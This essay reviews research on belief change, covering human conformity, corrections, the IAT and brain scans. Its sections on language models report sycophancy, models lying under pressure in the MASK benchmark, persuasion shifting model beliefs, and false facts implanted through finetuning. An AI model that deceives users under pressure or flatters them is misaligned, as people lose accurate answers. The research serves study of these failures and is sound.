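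So Graham and Yair also asked about fraud directly, using several methods to encourage honest answers. In a survey of about 5,000 people, some first read a request to say what they believed to be true and ignore their personal feelings. Others also read that people sometimes choose answers they don't really believe, which hinted that the researchers might notice. On a scale from 0 (Biden would definitely have won without fraud) to 1 (he definitely won only because of fraud), Republicans averaged 0.404 without any encouragement. The request lowered this by 0.005 and the hint raised it by 0.019, but either change could easily be due to chance.

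Another survey used a *list experiment*, which lets people admit to a belief without anyone knowing. Each person reports only how many statements on a list they agree with. Some people's lists include the statement about fraud and others' don't, so the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with it. A third survey gave people other ways to express related feelings, since someone might use a question about fraud to complain about something else. Similarly, a diner who liked the food but hated the service might rate the food badly if the restaurant asks only about the food. None of these methods made a statistically significant difference.

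Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, similarly concluded that insincere answers about older political rumours were very rare, though somewhat more common among Democrats. Several experiments encouraged Republicans to answer honestly about whether Barack Obama is a Muslim, and Democrats about whether federal officials knew of the 9/11 attacks in advance. None had a clear effect.

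These results don't necessarily conflict with the payment experiments. Few people know the federal debt, so a guess about it can easily follow party loyalty. Someone who has heard for months that an election was stolen has probably decided whether to believe it. However, PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports a later study by Graham, which found evidence that partisan gaps in views of the economy after the 2024 election may also reflect real differences in judgement.

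A sincere answer may not reflect a firm belief. About half of the people who endorsed the fraud claim in Graham and Yair's surveys were confident it was true, while the other half only found it plausible. Requests for honesty and bets cannot change a sincere guess, but a correction probably could.

### Answers in public and in private

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on social pressure in the 1950s. A participant sat with a group and said aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The task was easy, but the other members were working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. In these rounds, participants went along with the group about a third of the time. They went along much less often when they could write their answers privately.

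Someone who gives the wrong answer aloud and the right one on paper is showing what Kelman called compliance. But a wrong answer on paper doesn't prove that the person has come to believe it. They may doubt what they see because so many people disagree, and might regain their confidence after briefly looking at the lines alone.

*Conformity to the Opinions of Other People Lasts for No More Than 3 Days* (Huang, Kendrick and Yu, 2014) therefore tested how long conformity lasts. Participants rated how attractive faces were and then saw ratings from a group of their peers. They rated the same faces again after one day, three days, a week or three months. Their ratings had moved towards the group's after one and three days, but the effect had disappeared after a week.

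Huang, Kendrick and Yu take this as evidence that the group briefly changed people's private views, because someone who was only being polite would have little reason to keep agreeing with the group for three days. That seems reasonable, though people might also have remembered the group's ratings and used them when they were unsure. Brain recordings offer another way to look for a change in private views.

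A change can therefore be sincere and still fade, as many corrections do. However, opinions about faces are easier to shift than opinions about politics, and participants saw each group rating only briefly. The effect wore off during a week without further group ratings, but someone whose friends repeat a claim every week might never get such a break.

### Models that go along with the user

Language models often agree too readily with users, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their own views, so this training can reward agreement as well as accuracy.

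The closest equivalent to comparing public and private answers is the MASK benchmark, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed to separate honesty from accuracy. They first ask a model about a fact in neutral ways and treat its consistent answer as its belief. Then they ask in a setting that gives it a reason to say something else, for example by telling it that it works in public relations for a company that did something embarrassing. They count an answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the neutral one.

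A model that is wrong in both settings is inaccurate but not dishonest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that many leading models often lied under pressure. This shows that a changed answer need not mean a changed belief, since being assigned a job in public relations gives a model no evidence about what the company did. But the neutral answer is also only a statement, and may not match what the model believes. A model might also treat the instructions as a part to play, like an actor who says false things without trying to deceive the audience.

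Even the wording of a false claim can affect whether a model accepts it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) presented false facts to 18 models in 19 ways, producing about 66,000 sentences. For example, a model read that London is the capital of France, then answered two yes-or-no questions, whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. It counted as accepting the claim only if it said no to Paris and yes to London.

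Models accepted claims more often when the sentence was formal, appealed to emotion, cited an authority or took the form of a command, such as telling the model not to forget that London is the capital of France. They were less likely to accept that London "might be" the capital, or that someone's professor believes it is. Some of these differences are sensible, because an encyclopedia is better evidence than a professor's opinion about something outside their field, and "might be" is a weaker claim than "is". But an angry demand to accept that London is the capital adds no evidence, so a model that changes its answer in response is probably not doing so because it has learned something about France.

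Du and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to act as assistants, accepted fewer of the false claims than models without that training, and that larger models accepted fewer than smaller ones. A model that has only learned to continue text may go along with a false opening because the rest of a document usually agrees with its beginning. An assistant could be more likely to correct a plain error about Paris and still flatter users by agreeing with opinions that are harder to check.

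### Long conversations

A single false sentence gives a model little reason to change its position. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested longer exchanges. They asked a model for its position before and after a task, keeping the whole exchange in its prompt. In some tests, the model debated another model or faced ten rounds of persuasion. In others, it read long texts about politics or did research online.

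The study measured behaviour as well as stated beliefs. For example, a model's answer might support a ban on single-use plastics, and the model would later have to choose utensils for a task. Another model judged which position the choice implied. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each measure changed.

| Activity | GPT-5, stated belief | GPT-5, behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4, stated belief | Claude Sonnet 4, behaviour |
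|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Online research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Debate and persuasion had much larger effects on GPT-5 than reading did. The topics may explain part of the difference, because the debates concerned moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests, while the reading and research concerned political questions. Grok 4 had the largest change in stated belief after reading, at 27.2%. Models also vary from one answer to the next, so a figure as small as GPT-5's 1.7% may reflect only that variation.

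During debates, Claude's behaviour changed more often than its stated beliefs, while GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. When Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion, most of the change in stated beliefs came early, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. Schwitzgebel's driver Ben has the same lag, saying the bridge is closed before he stops driving to it. Ben has an old habit to overcome, but it is less clear why a model should need more persuasion to choose a different tool than to state a different opinion.

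Geng and colleagues call all of these changes belief shifts, although they note that neither statements nor behaviour need match what a model represents internally. Ren and colleagues would treat a similar change in answer as a lie. The cases differ because, between the two answers, MASK gives the model a motive to misreport and no evidence, while a debate gives it arguments, some of which may be good. On a hard question such as who should get a ventilator, nobody can say in general that a model ought to keep its first answer.

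The model's weights did not change, so these results are weak evidence about whether a belief stored in the weights can survive an argument. To test that, researchers first need to put a belief into the weights.

### Challenging implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues first asked open questions, without pressure, about each of their 24 false facts, then repeated the questions under several kinds of challenge.

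One challenge was a system prompt warning that the model had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Models that held the false fact only because of a prompt went back to the truth much more often after this warning. The warning only slightly reduced belief among models trained with SDF, which usually kept the false fact.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the prompted models. They had two conflicting instructions, one to accept the false fact and another to ignore what they had been taught, while the SDF models had no competing instruction. The result may therefore reflect how models handle conflicting instructions as much as how firmly they believe things.

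In the second challenge, a model read a text containing the false fact and had to identify the error. SDF models usually missed it, except when the fact was among the least plausible. This test is harder in one respect, because the question implies that the text contains an error. A model that merely repeated the claim when asked about it might well have spotted the error here.

The researchers also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against each fact over four turns, pointing out where it contradicted other things the model accepted. Prompted models often conceded. Most SDF models kept asserting the false fact, and some argued that Claude was mistaken, citing supporting details from the fact's background story. As with the other challenges, the models did worst on egregious falsehoods, and models edited with AlphaEdit also did badly.

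A person who has been misled may notice if they stop to think. To test whether the same is true of models, the researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They varied its reasoning in four ways: they asked for between 0 and 30 steps, asked for more or less rigorous analysis, told it to think for between five seconds and a full working day, or fixed the number of tokens it could use. They always told it to think critically and look for contradictions with other facts.

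None of these methods consistently reduced belief in the false facts. In one example, the model recalled the common recommendation to bake cakes at 350°F, compared it with 450°F and settled on 450°F. When a model reached a conclusion early in its reasoning, whether true or false, it rarely changed it later. However, the researchers only tested reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens, because beyond that the model mostly repeated itself. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training doesn't reward models for questioning what they firmly believe, so a model trained to do that might benefit more from longer reasoning.

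The cake example also suggests that SDF doesn't completely overwrite the old fact. The model could still mention 350°F as common advice, but it no longer treated that advice as correct. People who have changed their minds can also remember their old answer, so remembering an answer doesn't prove that someone still believes it.

### What resistance can mean

A model can keep its answer when given a counterargument because the claim fits with much else that it treats as true, or because it was trained to defend its answers. Ranking beliefs by how much pressure they survive doesn't separate these two cases.

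*Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief* (2026) gives a reason to take the second explanation seriously. Over several turns, Huang, Kwak and An tried to persuade six models to accept false answers about general knowledge, medicine and social bias. The first attempt at persuasion produced 82.5% of the smallest model's changes of belief. The models gave up their answers sooner when they were asked how confident they were.

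The researchers then fine-tuned some models to resist persuasion. GPT-4o-mini reached 98.6% robustness and Mistral 7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%, but Llama models remained easy to persuade even after training on their own failures. It seems unlikely that GPT-4o-mini came to believe all its answers more deeply. It may instead have learned to hold its position when a user argues with it, and a model with this habit would probably defend an implanted falsehood too.

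Concessions are just as hard to interpret. A sycophantic model may give up a claim when challenged but keep using it in its next calculation, like a person who says "you're probably right" to end a conversation. If Slocum and colleagues had used a more agreeable model, the same implanted facts might have looked shallower.

Comparing false facts in the same model helps with this problem. A model with a general habit of defending its answers should defend an inverse cube law of gravity just as strongly as a wrong baking temperature, so the habit can't easily explain why the egregious facts gave way and the others did not. But the habit might still explain part of the overall resistance. Researchers could check by challenging ordinary true facts in the same way. If a model defends 450°F about as well as an unaltered model defends 350°F, it is treating the implanted fact like ordinary knowledge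 in this respect, even if habit contributes to both.

Testing whether a model changes its answer when it should, and only then, is better than testing resistance alone. *When Should Models Change Their Minds* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which software can work out exactly which answers the evidence still allows. In one, a model has to find a hidden rule about three numbers. Suppose the possible rules are that the numbers increase or that they add up to more than 10. Evidence that 3, 8, 1 follows the rule eliminates the first possibility. If that evidence is then corrected, so that 3, 8, 1 breaks the rule, the model has to bring back the first possibility and drop the second.

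The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B failed on this puzzle before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for listing the right possibilities. A test case counted as a failure if the model made the error in any of three attempts.

| Type of failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer when the evidence still supports it | 47.0% | 6.0% |
| Fails to change after a correction | 60.0% | 8.0% |
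| Gives a wrong answer after irrelevant information | 83.7% | 18.6% |

The untrained model changed its answers too easily in some cases and not easily enough in others, so training it simply to change less would have fixed one problem and worsened the other. The training also helped on a different puzzle about faulty circuits, which suggests that the model learned something more general than the answers to one game.

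These puzzles concern beliefs that a model forms during a conversation, and Xu and colleagues designed them so that knowledge from earlier training would not matter. Researchers could run a similar test on implanted facts. They could tell one copy of a model that a reliable thermometer shows cakes burning at 450°F, and only insist to another copy that 450°F is wrong. If the model holds the belief as a reasonable person would, it should respond more to the thermometer evidence. If it rejects both challenges equally, its firmness may have little to do with what it knows about cakes.

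## Fast responses and indirect measures

Payment, privacy and argument leave people time to decide what to say. Someone who learned long ago that the Earth goes round the sun could use that time to set aside an older idea that the sun goes round the Earth, and nobody would notice. To detect the older idea, psychologists make people answer quickly or measure how long they take. Such tests are *implicit measures*, which infer an attitude or belief from speed, errors or associations rather than from a direct statement.

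If a new belief has replaced an old one, people should answer a question about it as fast as any other question of the same difficulty. If both beliefs remain and imply different answers, people have to resolve the conflict, which takes time and sometimes leads to errors. But people are also slow when a question is unfamiliar or ambiguous, so researchers need questions that differ only in whether the old belief implies the right answer.

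### Statements that contradict intuition

In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) tried to write such questions for ten subjects. They drew on earlier research into what children think before they learn the science, and wrote four statements of similar length and form for each idea.

| Statement | Childhood intuition | Science |
|---|---|---|
| The moon revolves around the Earth | True | True |
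| The sun revolves around the moon | False | False |
| The sun revolves around the Earth | True | False |
| The Earth revolves around the sun | False | True |

Sixty-five college students judged 200 statements as true or false, as fast as they could without sacrificing accuracy. In all ten topics, they were more accurate and faster when intuition and science agreed than when they conflicted, though in two topics the difference in speed could have been due to chance. The table shows six of the topics.

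| Subject | Correct when intuition agrees | Correct when it conflicts | Time when intuition agrees | Time when it conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 3.53 s | 4.13 s |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 2.83 s | 3.35 s |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 3.46 s | 3.70 s |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 3.80 s | 3.97 s |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 4.00 s | 4.15 s |
| Thermodynamics | 85% | 61% | 3.59 s | 4.15 s |

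The same researchers published a larger version in 2012 as *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions*. Its 150 students took almost half a second longer on the counterintuitive statements, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*. The conflict appeared for 86% of the 50 ideas tested.

A delay suggests that a discarded belief has survived only if the person did discard it. On the counterintuitive statements about evolution and mechanics, the students did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, so many of them probably still held the intuitive theory or had no firm view. The delay mostly remained when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, but in these two subjects many of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

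A few statements are also debatable. The researchers marked "Fire is composed of matter" as false, yet a flame contains hot gas and soot, so a student who knows some chemistry has good reason to hesitate.

Shtulman and Valcarcel expected old theories to interfere less in subjects that people master early in childhood. Accuracy fitted this prediction, but their figures for speed are inconsistent. In the text, they report an average delay of 507 milliseconds for subjects learned later and 375 for those learned early. The times they list for the five later subjects give an average delay of 300 milliseconds, which would reverse the result.

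### Are the statements just harder?

People may take longer to retrieve counterintuitive facts because they learned them less thoroughly, not because an old belief interferes. Scientific American's article raises this objection and gives two replies. The students who did best overall were especially slow on the counterintuitive statements, although better learning should have made them faster. And in a study by Goldberg and Thompson-Schill, even biology professors at Yale took longer to classify plants as living things than to classify animals as living things.

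Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, tested the idea further by giving the 200 statements to 104 students and 48 older adults, whose average age was 65. The delay averaged 0.36 seconds for the students and 0.69 for the older adults. The older adults' slower responses overall don't fully explain this difference, because the delay added about 15% to their times and about 10% to the students'. Fractions raised the average considerably, with a delay of 2.11 seconds among older adults. That delay may simply reflect an extra step of reasoning needed to judge, for example, whether 1/13 is greater than 1/30.

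Ten of the older adults were science professors. They made fewer mistakes than the others, and their accuracy dropped by 9 percentage points on counterintuitive statements, compared with 20 for non-professors. Their delay was 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.72 for non-professors and 0.82 for humanities professors. Shtulman and Harrington conclude that expertise improves accuracy without removing the delay. With only ten scientists, the study could easily have missed a real reduction in the delay, but poor learning can't easily explain why the scientists were delayed at all.

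People may also be slow to judge counterintuitive statements because the words in them rarely occur together. Writers describe crocodiles as alive more often than they describe grass as alive, so "crocodiles are alive" may be easier to process. Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, compared this explanation with the idea of competing theories. They had 134 students judge 400 statements each about life or matter. They measured word association by searching a database of published documents, where "alive" appeared in 1.38% of those that mentioned crocodiles and 0.52% of those that mentioned grass. They measured how well each thing fitted an intuitive theory of life by asking students whether it moves on its own, has goals and senses its surroundings. Crocodiles scored 4.8 out of 5, grass 2.8 and fire 2.2.

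These ratings accounted for 26% of the variation in response times on average, and word association for 5%. For accuracy, the figures were 35% and 10%. Shtulman and Legare point out that the comparison may favour the ratings, which came from the same students who judged the statements, whereas the database covered many kinds of writing by many authors. A search for "sun", "revolves" and "earth" also doesn't distinguish between the sun revolving around the earth and the earth revolving around the sun. In this study, students who had taken more science courses were faster on the counterintuitive statements, as the learning explanation predicts.

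The ratings may not measure an old theory either. People take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is because penguins are less typical birds, and few people ever held a theory that penguins were not birds. Grass is likewise a less typical living thing than a crocodile, so someone who decides by comparing features will take longer to confirm that grass is alive, even if they hold only one belief about what is alive.

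Alzheimer's disease gives better evidence that the childhood theory itself survives. According to Shtulman and Harrington, patients tend to define life by movement, seldom name plants as living things, and judge the sun and wind to be alive, while healthy people of the same age don't. The disease may expose a theory that patients have kept since childhood, or it might damage fine distinctions first and leave them with cruder ideas that happen to resemble a child's.

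### Scientists in a hurry

Children often explain nature by its purpose, for example by saying that it rains so that flowers can drink. Scientists reject such explanations for rain, rocks and the sun. *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (Kelemen, Rottman and Seston, 2013) tested whether scientists would still reject them when they had little time to think.

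Physical scientists from leading American universities judged explanations as true or false, some with a time limit and some without. When they had to hurry, they accepted more mistaken purpose-based explanations, such as "the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize". So did students and other adults of a similar age. The scientists accepted fewer of these explanations overall than the comparison groups. But in a second study they did no better than humanities scholars, so their advantage may come from a long education rather than from training in science.

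An error under time pressure is more informative than a slow correct answer, since it shows which answer the person is inclined to give. The scientists also remained accurate on control statements, so time pressure had not made them careless in general. But plants do use sunlight to photosynthesise, and someone reading quickly could recognise this fact and miss that "so that" turns it into a claim about purpose. They could make this mistake without believing, even briefly, that the sun shines in order to help plants.

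### Sorting faces and words

Social psychologists have used response speed to study prejudice for longer, because people may hide a prejudice or not know they have one. Juliet, the professor in Schwitzgebel's example, would be an obvious person to test, because she sincerely defends racial equality but reacts differently to Black and white students.

In the race version of the *Implicit Association Test* (IAT), a person sorts faces and words with two keys. In one part, white faces and good words share a key, while Black faces and bad words share the other. In another part, the pairings switch. The score is

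*D* = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) / *s*

where *t*₁ is the average time when white faces share a key with good words, *t*₂ the average when Black faces do, and *s* the standard deviation of the person's times, a measure of how much they vary. If someone averages 740 milliseconds in the first part and 900 in the second, and *s* is 400, then *D* = 160/400 = 0.4. Researchers read a positive score as an implicit preference for white people.

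Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, tested whether implicit racial preferences stay lower after an intervention. They chose nine interventions that had reduced these preferences immediately in an earlier comparison. In the first of two experiments, 1,021 non-Black students took the IAT after one of these interventions or after none, and most retook it about three days later. The table gives average scores for some of the groups.

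| Intervention | IAT score straight afterwards | IAT score about three days later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Reading a vivid story in which a white man attacks the reader and a Black man comes to the rescue | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Planning to think "good" on seeing a Black face | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Responding to Black faces paired with good words | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Learning how to fake the test | 0.05 | 0.50 |

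By the second session, no group scored reliably lower than the students who received no intervention. The first experiment was too small to detect modest effects, so Lai and colleagues ran a second with 5,295 students from 17 universities and a shorter delay. Across the two experiments, all nine interventions lowered scores immediately, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later.

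The students' scores may have dropped and recovered without any change in their associations. Several interventions told students what to think about during the test, such as the story they had just read or "Black = Good". The largest drop came from teaching students to slow down and speed up in the right places, which the researchers included as a sham because it presumably leaves associations alone. The other interventions may also have changed only how students approached the test that day. The students' stated racial preferences didn't change at any point.

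### How much a score can tell us

If a test measures something stable, people should get similar scores when they take it twice. Lai and colleagues found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.30 between students' IAT scores on different occasions, compared with 0.84 for stated preferences. They used a shortened IAT, and the interventions may have affected some students more than others, both of which could lower the correlation. Greenwald and Lai's 2020 review, *Implicit Social Cognition*, puts the usual correlation at about 0.50. At that level, people who score well above the mean on one test will, on average, be only half as far above it on the next.

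One IAT score is therefore poor evidence of what a person believes. Random errors mostly cancel out in averages over hundreds of people, so the test's low reliability doesn't explain why every group's average returned to about the control group's level. Low reliability matters more when researchers ask whether the people whose scores changed also behaved differently, because they can't tell very well whose associations changed.

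Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants on topics from prejudice to addiction. Most procedures had weak effects on implicit measures, usually less than 0.3 standard deviations. Their effects on stated attitudes were smaller and less consistent, and their effects on behaviour were trivial. Changes in the implicit measures didn't account for the changes in behaviour.

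If implicit associations caused everyday discrimination or snacking, behaviour should change when the associations do. Perhaps they don't cause it. But a change of a fraction of a standard deviation that lasts an hour might also affect behaviour too little to detect, and noise in the IAT would hide part of any connection. In WashU's *Change the bias, change the behavior?*, Lai said that the existing studies could not distinguish between these explanations. Those studies were mostly brief and relied heavily on students.

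Only 22 of 585 experiments measured implicit associations again after the first session, according to an earlier count that Lai and colleagues cite. Nine of these found lasting change, seven found none and six had mixed results. So lasting change may be possible, but there is little evidence about what produces it.

### One fact that reverses an impression

Melissa Ferguson, Jeremy Cone and Thomas Mann have found much faster and more complete changes in implicit evaluations of strangers whom participants had only just learned about. In *He Did What?* (2015), Cone and Ferguson told participants many favourable facts about a man called Bob, and then a single bad one, that he had been convicted of molesting children. Participants' implicit evaluations of Bob turned negative within minutes, but only if they took the new fact as a sign of his real character, and merely associating him with something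 bad was not enough.

Mann and Ferguson's *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?* (2015) reversed an impression in the other direction. Participants read that Francis West had broken into his neighbours' houses, caused damage and taken precious things, and they formed a negative implicit evaluation of him. When they learned that the houses had been on fire and the precious things were children, their implicit evaluation became positive. Good news about West that didn't explain the break-ins did not reverse the negative evaluation, and the reversal required enough attention to think the story through. In one experiment, the new evaluation was still present after three days, by which time Lai and colleagues' interventions no longer had a detectable effect.

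The fires in the Francis West story work in roughly the same way as the petrol-soaked rags in Johnson and Seifert's warehouse story. They give people another explanation for what they already know, so that none of it still supports the first impression. A story about a Black rescuer, however, only adds one invented example to the racial attitudes a person has absorbed over many years, and gives them no reason to reinterpret the rest of what they have learned.

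An impression that is ten minutes old is also easier to change than a long-held one. Participants had one source of information about West, whereas films, news and conversation may reinforce a racial association every week. The experiments refute the idea that implicit evaluations can change only slowly, through repetition. They are weaker evidence that a single fact could change a long-held association. We also can't tell from a changed score whether the first impression is gone or the second one is just stronger.

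### Association tests for language models

Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted the IAT for language models in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025). They tested eight models trained to avoid offensive and prejudiced answers, including GPT-4 and versions of Claude 3 and Llama 2. All are now several generations old. The models appeared largely unbiased on standard tests, whose questions about stereotypes are fairly direct.

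In the association test, a model receives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words about home and work. It must write one of the names next to each word. To score the result, the researchers take the share of each person's words that fits the stereotype, add the two shares and subtract 1. If 80% of Ben's words concern work and 80% of Julia's concern home, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Random assignment gives about 0, and a perfect match with the stereotype gives 1. Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations involving race, gender, religion and health.

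They also had models make decisions about two people at once. GPT-4 tended to recommend people with white-sounding names for supervisory jobs and people with African, Asian or Hispanic names for clerical ones. It suggested science to men and humanities to women. A model's associations predicted its decisions to some extent, so here the indirect test seems to have picked up something relevant to behaviour that the direct questions had missed.

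When given to a language model, the test lacks the time pressure that makes the IAT an implicit measure for people, who must respond before they can think. The model reads a request and writes an answer, just as it does when someone asks whether women are bad at science, so the result is another stated answer, just to a different question. A model that recognised the test could split the words evenly, and developers could train it to do so without changing its hiring recommendations.

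The instructions also require the model to assign words to people identified only by name. The model may choose words it has learned tend to occur with each name because it has no other information. Someone playing a guessing game could do the same while rejecting the stereotype, and critics of the human IAT similarly argue that it may measure what people know about their culture. The model's decisions are better evidence of a bias that matters. If a model recommends Ben for a management job only because of his name, the recommendation is unfair whether or not the model believes anything about women.

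Limiting how much a model writes before it answers would be closer to putting a person under time pressure. Slocum and colleagues did this with implanted facts, and their model mostly gave the same answer with or without room to reason. The probabilities a model gives to possible answers may be a closer equivalent of a person's hesitation. A model trained to say that cakes bake at 450°F might give that answer a probability of 99%, or it might give it 60% and the old answer of 350°F most of the rest. Both models would usually say 450°F, but only the second would show signs of competition between the two answers. Researchers would still need to compare these probabilities with those for ordinary facts of similar difficulty, because a model can also be unsure about a recipe that nobody has altered.

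## Brain recordings during correction and conformity

Huang, Kendrick and Yu could not rule out that people who kept agreeing with a group's ratings of faces were just remembering those ratings. Brain recordings might help if a real change in memory or perception involves different brain activity from going along with the group.

Studies of correction and conformity usually record brain activity with functional MRI (fMRI) or EEG. fMRI tracks oxygen in the blood, which changes as blood flow to active neurons increases over a few seconds. A typical scan divides the brain into about 50,000 cubes, each about 3 millimetres wide, and measures them every two or three seconds. One cube of cortex can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. EEG uses electrodes on the scalp to time voltage changes to within thousandths of a second, but the skull blurs the signals, so it is hard to tell where they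 come from.

Neither method can pick out the cells that store the belief that a particular bridge is closed, so researchers average over many claims and look for places where brain activity differs between two conditions.

### Memories of a film

In *Following the Crowd* (2011), Edelson, Sharot and colleagues showed a documentary to 30 adults in small groups. A few days later, each person answered questions about it alone. They then answered again in an fMRI scanner, after seeing what the rest of their group had supposedly said. For some questions that a person had got right, the researchers made up a wrong answer and attributed it to everyone else in the group. Participants went along with the wrong answer about 68% of the time.

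A week later, the researchers told participants that the others' answers had been random, then tested them again. Participants returned to their original answer in about 59% of the cases where they had gone along with the group, and kept the wrong answer in the other 41%. Since they had gone along with the group in about 68% of the attempts to mislead them, about 28% of all attempts (0.68 × 0.41) had a lasting effect.

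*Social Conformity in Autism* reports a later experiment with the same design and very similar results. Lasting errors followed 27.0% of attempts to mislead non-autistic participants and 28.1% of attempts to mislead autistic participants. For non-autistic participants, the rate fell to 19.2% when the wrong answers came from a computer algorithm instead of other people.

The participants who went back to their original answers had learned nothing new about the film and had only lost their reason to trust the group, so their original memories had probably survived. Some may have guessed, since a guess between two possible answers is right half the time. But this evidence that the memories survived comes from what participants said and doesn't depend on the brain scans.

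When people made the errors that lasted, the scans showed more activity in the hippocampus, which helps to form memories, and in the amygdala, which responds to emotional and social information. Activity in the two regions was also more closely linked. Edelson and colleagues concluded that the group had changed people's memories in these cases, whereas the temporary errors were closer to outward compliance.

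In a follow-up, *Brain substrates of recovery from misleading influence*, Edelson, Dudai and colleagues (2014) proposed how the early activity might prevent a later correction. The more the amygdala seemed to influence memory activity in the hippocampus while people were being misled, the less active a part of the prefrontal cortex associated with correcting the error was later. This finding comes from a statistical model of observed activity, so something else, such as a weak original memory, could have caused both.

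The first study's result is more convincing because the scans took place a week before anyone knew which errors would last. However, the hippocampus may have stored the group's answer alongside the memory of the film. If the group's answer later came to mind more easily, the person would make a lasting error even though the original memory still existed.

*Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory* addresses this possibility by comparing patterns of activity across many cubes instead of average activity in a region. If the pattern during a memory test resembles the pattern when the person first saw an event, the original memory is probably involved. People saw an event, received inaccurate information about it and then took a test. When they gave a false answer, the original information and the misinformation competed in the hippocampus, and the lateral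 prefrontal cortex seemed to resolve the conflict. Traces of the original in the lateral parietal cortex predicted correct answers. The researchers take this as evidence that people store several versions of an event.

Brain activity patterns can also reflect something other than the memory itself. *Shared memories of event details in the human brain* reports that people who later had the same false memory showed similar patterns in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex when they read the misinformation. This region helps people understand what others are thinking. The participants thought the misinformation came from other witnesses, so their patterns may have been similar because they judged the witnesses in similar ways.

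Other researchers have looked for signs of private change in different parts of the brain. *ERP correlates of social conformity in a line judgment task* describes an experiment by Berns and colleagues in which people rotated shapes in their minds. Other people's wrong answers affected activity in regions involved in mental rotation, which would be expected if the group changed how people saw the shapes. According to the review *The neuroscience of social conformity*, the strength of the medial frontal cortex's response to disagreement predicted changes in people's preferences several months later in one study.

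### Corrections in the scanner

Psychologists have also used fMRI to compare the two main explanations of the continued influence effect. If model updating fails, brain activity might differ while people hear a retraction, whereas if retrieval fails, it might differ when they answer questions.

Gordon, Brooks and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Misinformation Processing*, played 22 short news reports to 26 people. One report was about the collapse of a new office building. Some participants heard that onlookers blamed a fire, while others heard only when the building collapsed. Everyone then heard the same sentence, that fire crews had found no evidence of a fire. This sentence retracted earlier information for the first group but was an ordinary detail for the second, so its wording could not explain a difference in brain activity.

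Participants then rated how far they agreed with various statements, for example that fire alarms would probably have gone off. Across all the reports, agreement averaged 4.42 out of 9 after a retraction and 2.89 when there had been nothing to retract. The precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain, was less active while people listened to the key sentence if it was a retraction. Earlier studies had linked this region to combining sentences into a coherent story, so Gordon and colleagues suggested that people had failed to integrate the retraction. They found no overall difference in brain activity when people answered the questions.

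But the precuneus belongs to a network that also responds to task difficulty. A retraction may take more effort to understand, even if the listener eventually integrates it fully.

*Keeping Track of 'Alternative Facts'*, by Gordon, Quadflieg and colleagues, describes two later experiments by the same team. Participants played a newspaper editor who read a story, received a fact-checked version and then judged which photos suited it. For example, someone might read that a flood had washed away a bridge, and then that a fire had destroyed it. In the first experiment, participants saw one photo and had to say whether it matched the verified story. They were right 78% of the time when the photo showed the retracted cause, compared with 85% when a wrong photo followed a story that the fact-checkers had confirmed.

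The second experiment had a better comparison. People chose between a correct photo and a wrong one, which showed either the retracted cause or a cause that nobody had mentioned, such as high winds. In the 27 people with usable scans, the precuneus and the left angular gyrus, a region near the back of the brain's surface, were more active when the retracted cause appeared. Gordon and colleagues argue that people must have kept the false version in memory, since otherwise both wrong photos would have been equally new.

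That is a good argument that the participants remembered the flood, but it does not show that they still believed in it. Someone who fully accepts the correction will also recognise a picture of a flood as part of the first version of the story. The analysis included only correct choices, and Gordon and colleagues cite magnetic brain stimulation research that links the precuneus to remembering where information came from. The extra activity could therefore come from participants recalling that the flood was the version to reject.

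The earlier experiment found a difference while people read corrections, but these two did not. The earlier analysis used a more lenient statistical threshold, which makes false positives more likely. But people who read dozens of corrections in under an hour may become wary of everything they read, which could hide a real difference.

EEG can track the timing of this processing more precisely than fMRI. Recordings suggest that corrections are harder to process than confirmations. They also suggest that people rely less on misinformation when a correction comes with an alternative explanation, apparently because they monitor their memories more carefully. This may partly explain why the petrol-soaked rags explanation helped in the warehouse experiment. But neither an EEG nor an fMRI response to a correction shows by itself whether the person accepted it.

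### Physics experts and faulty circuits

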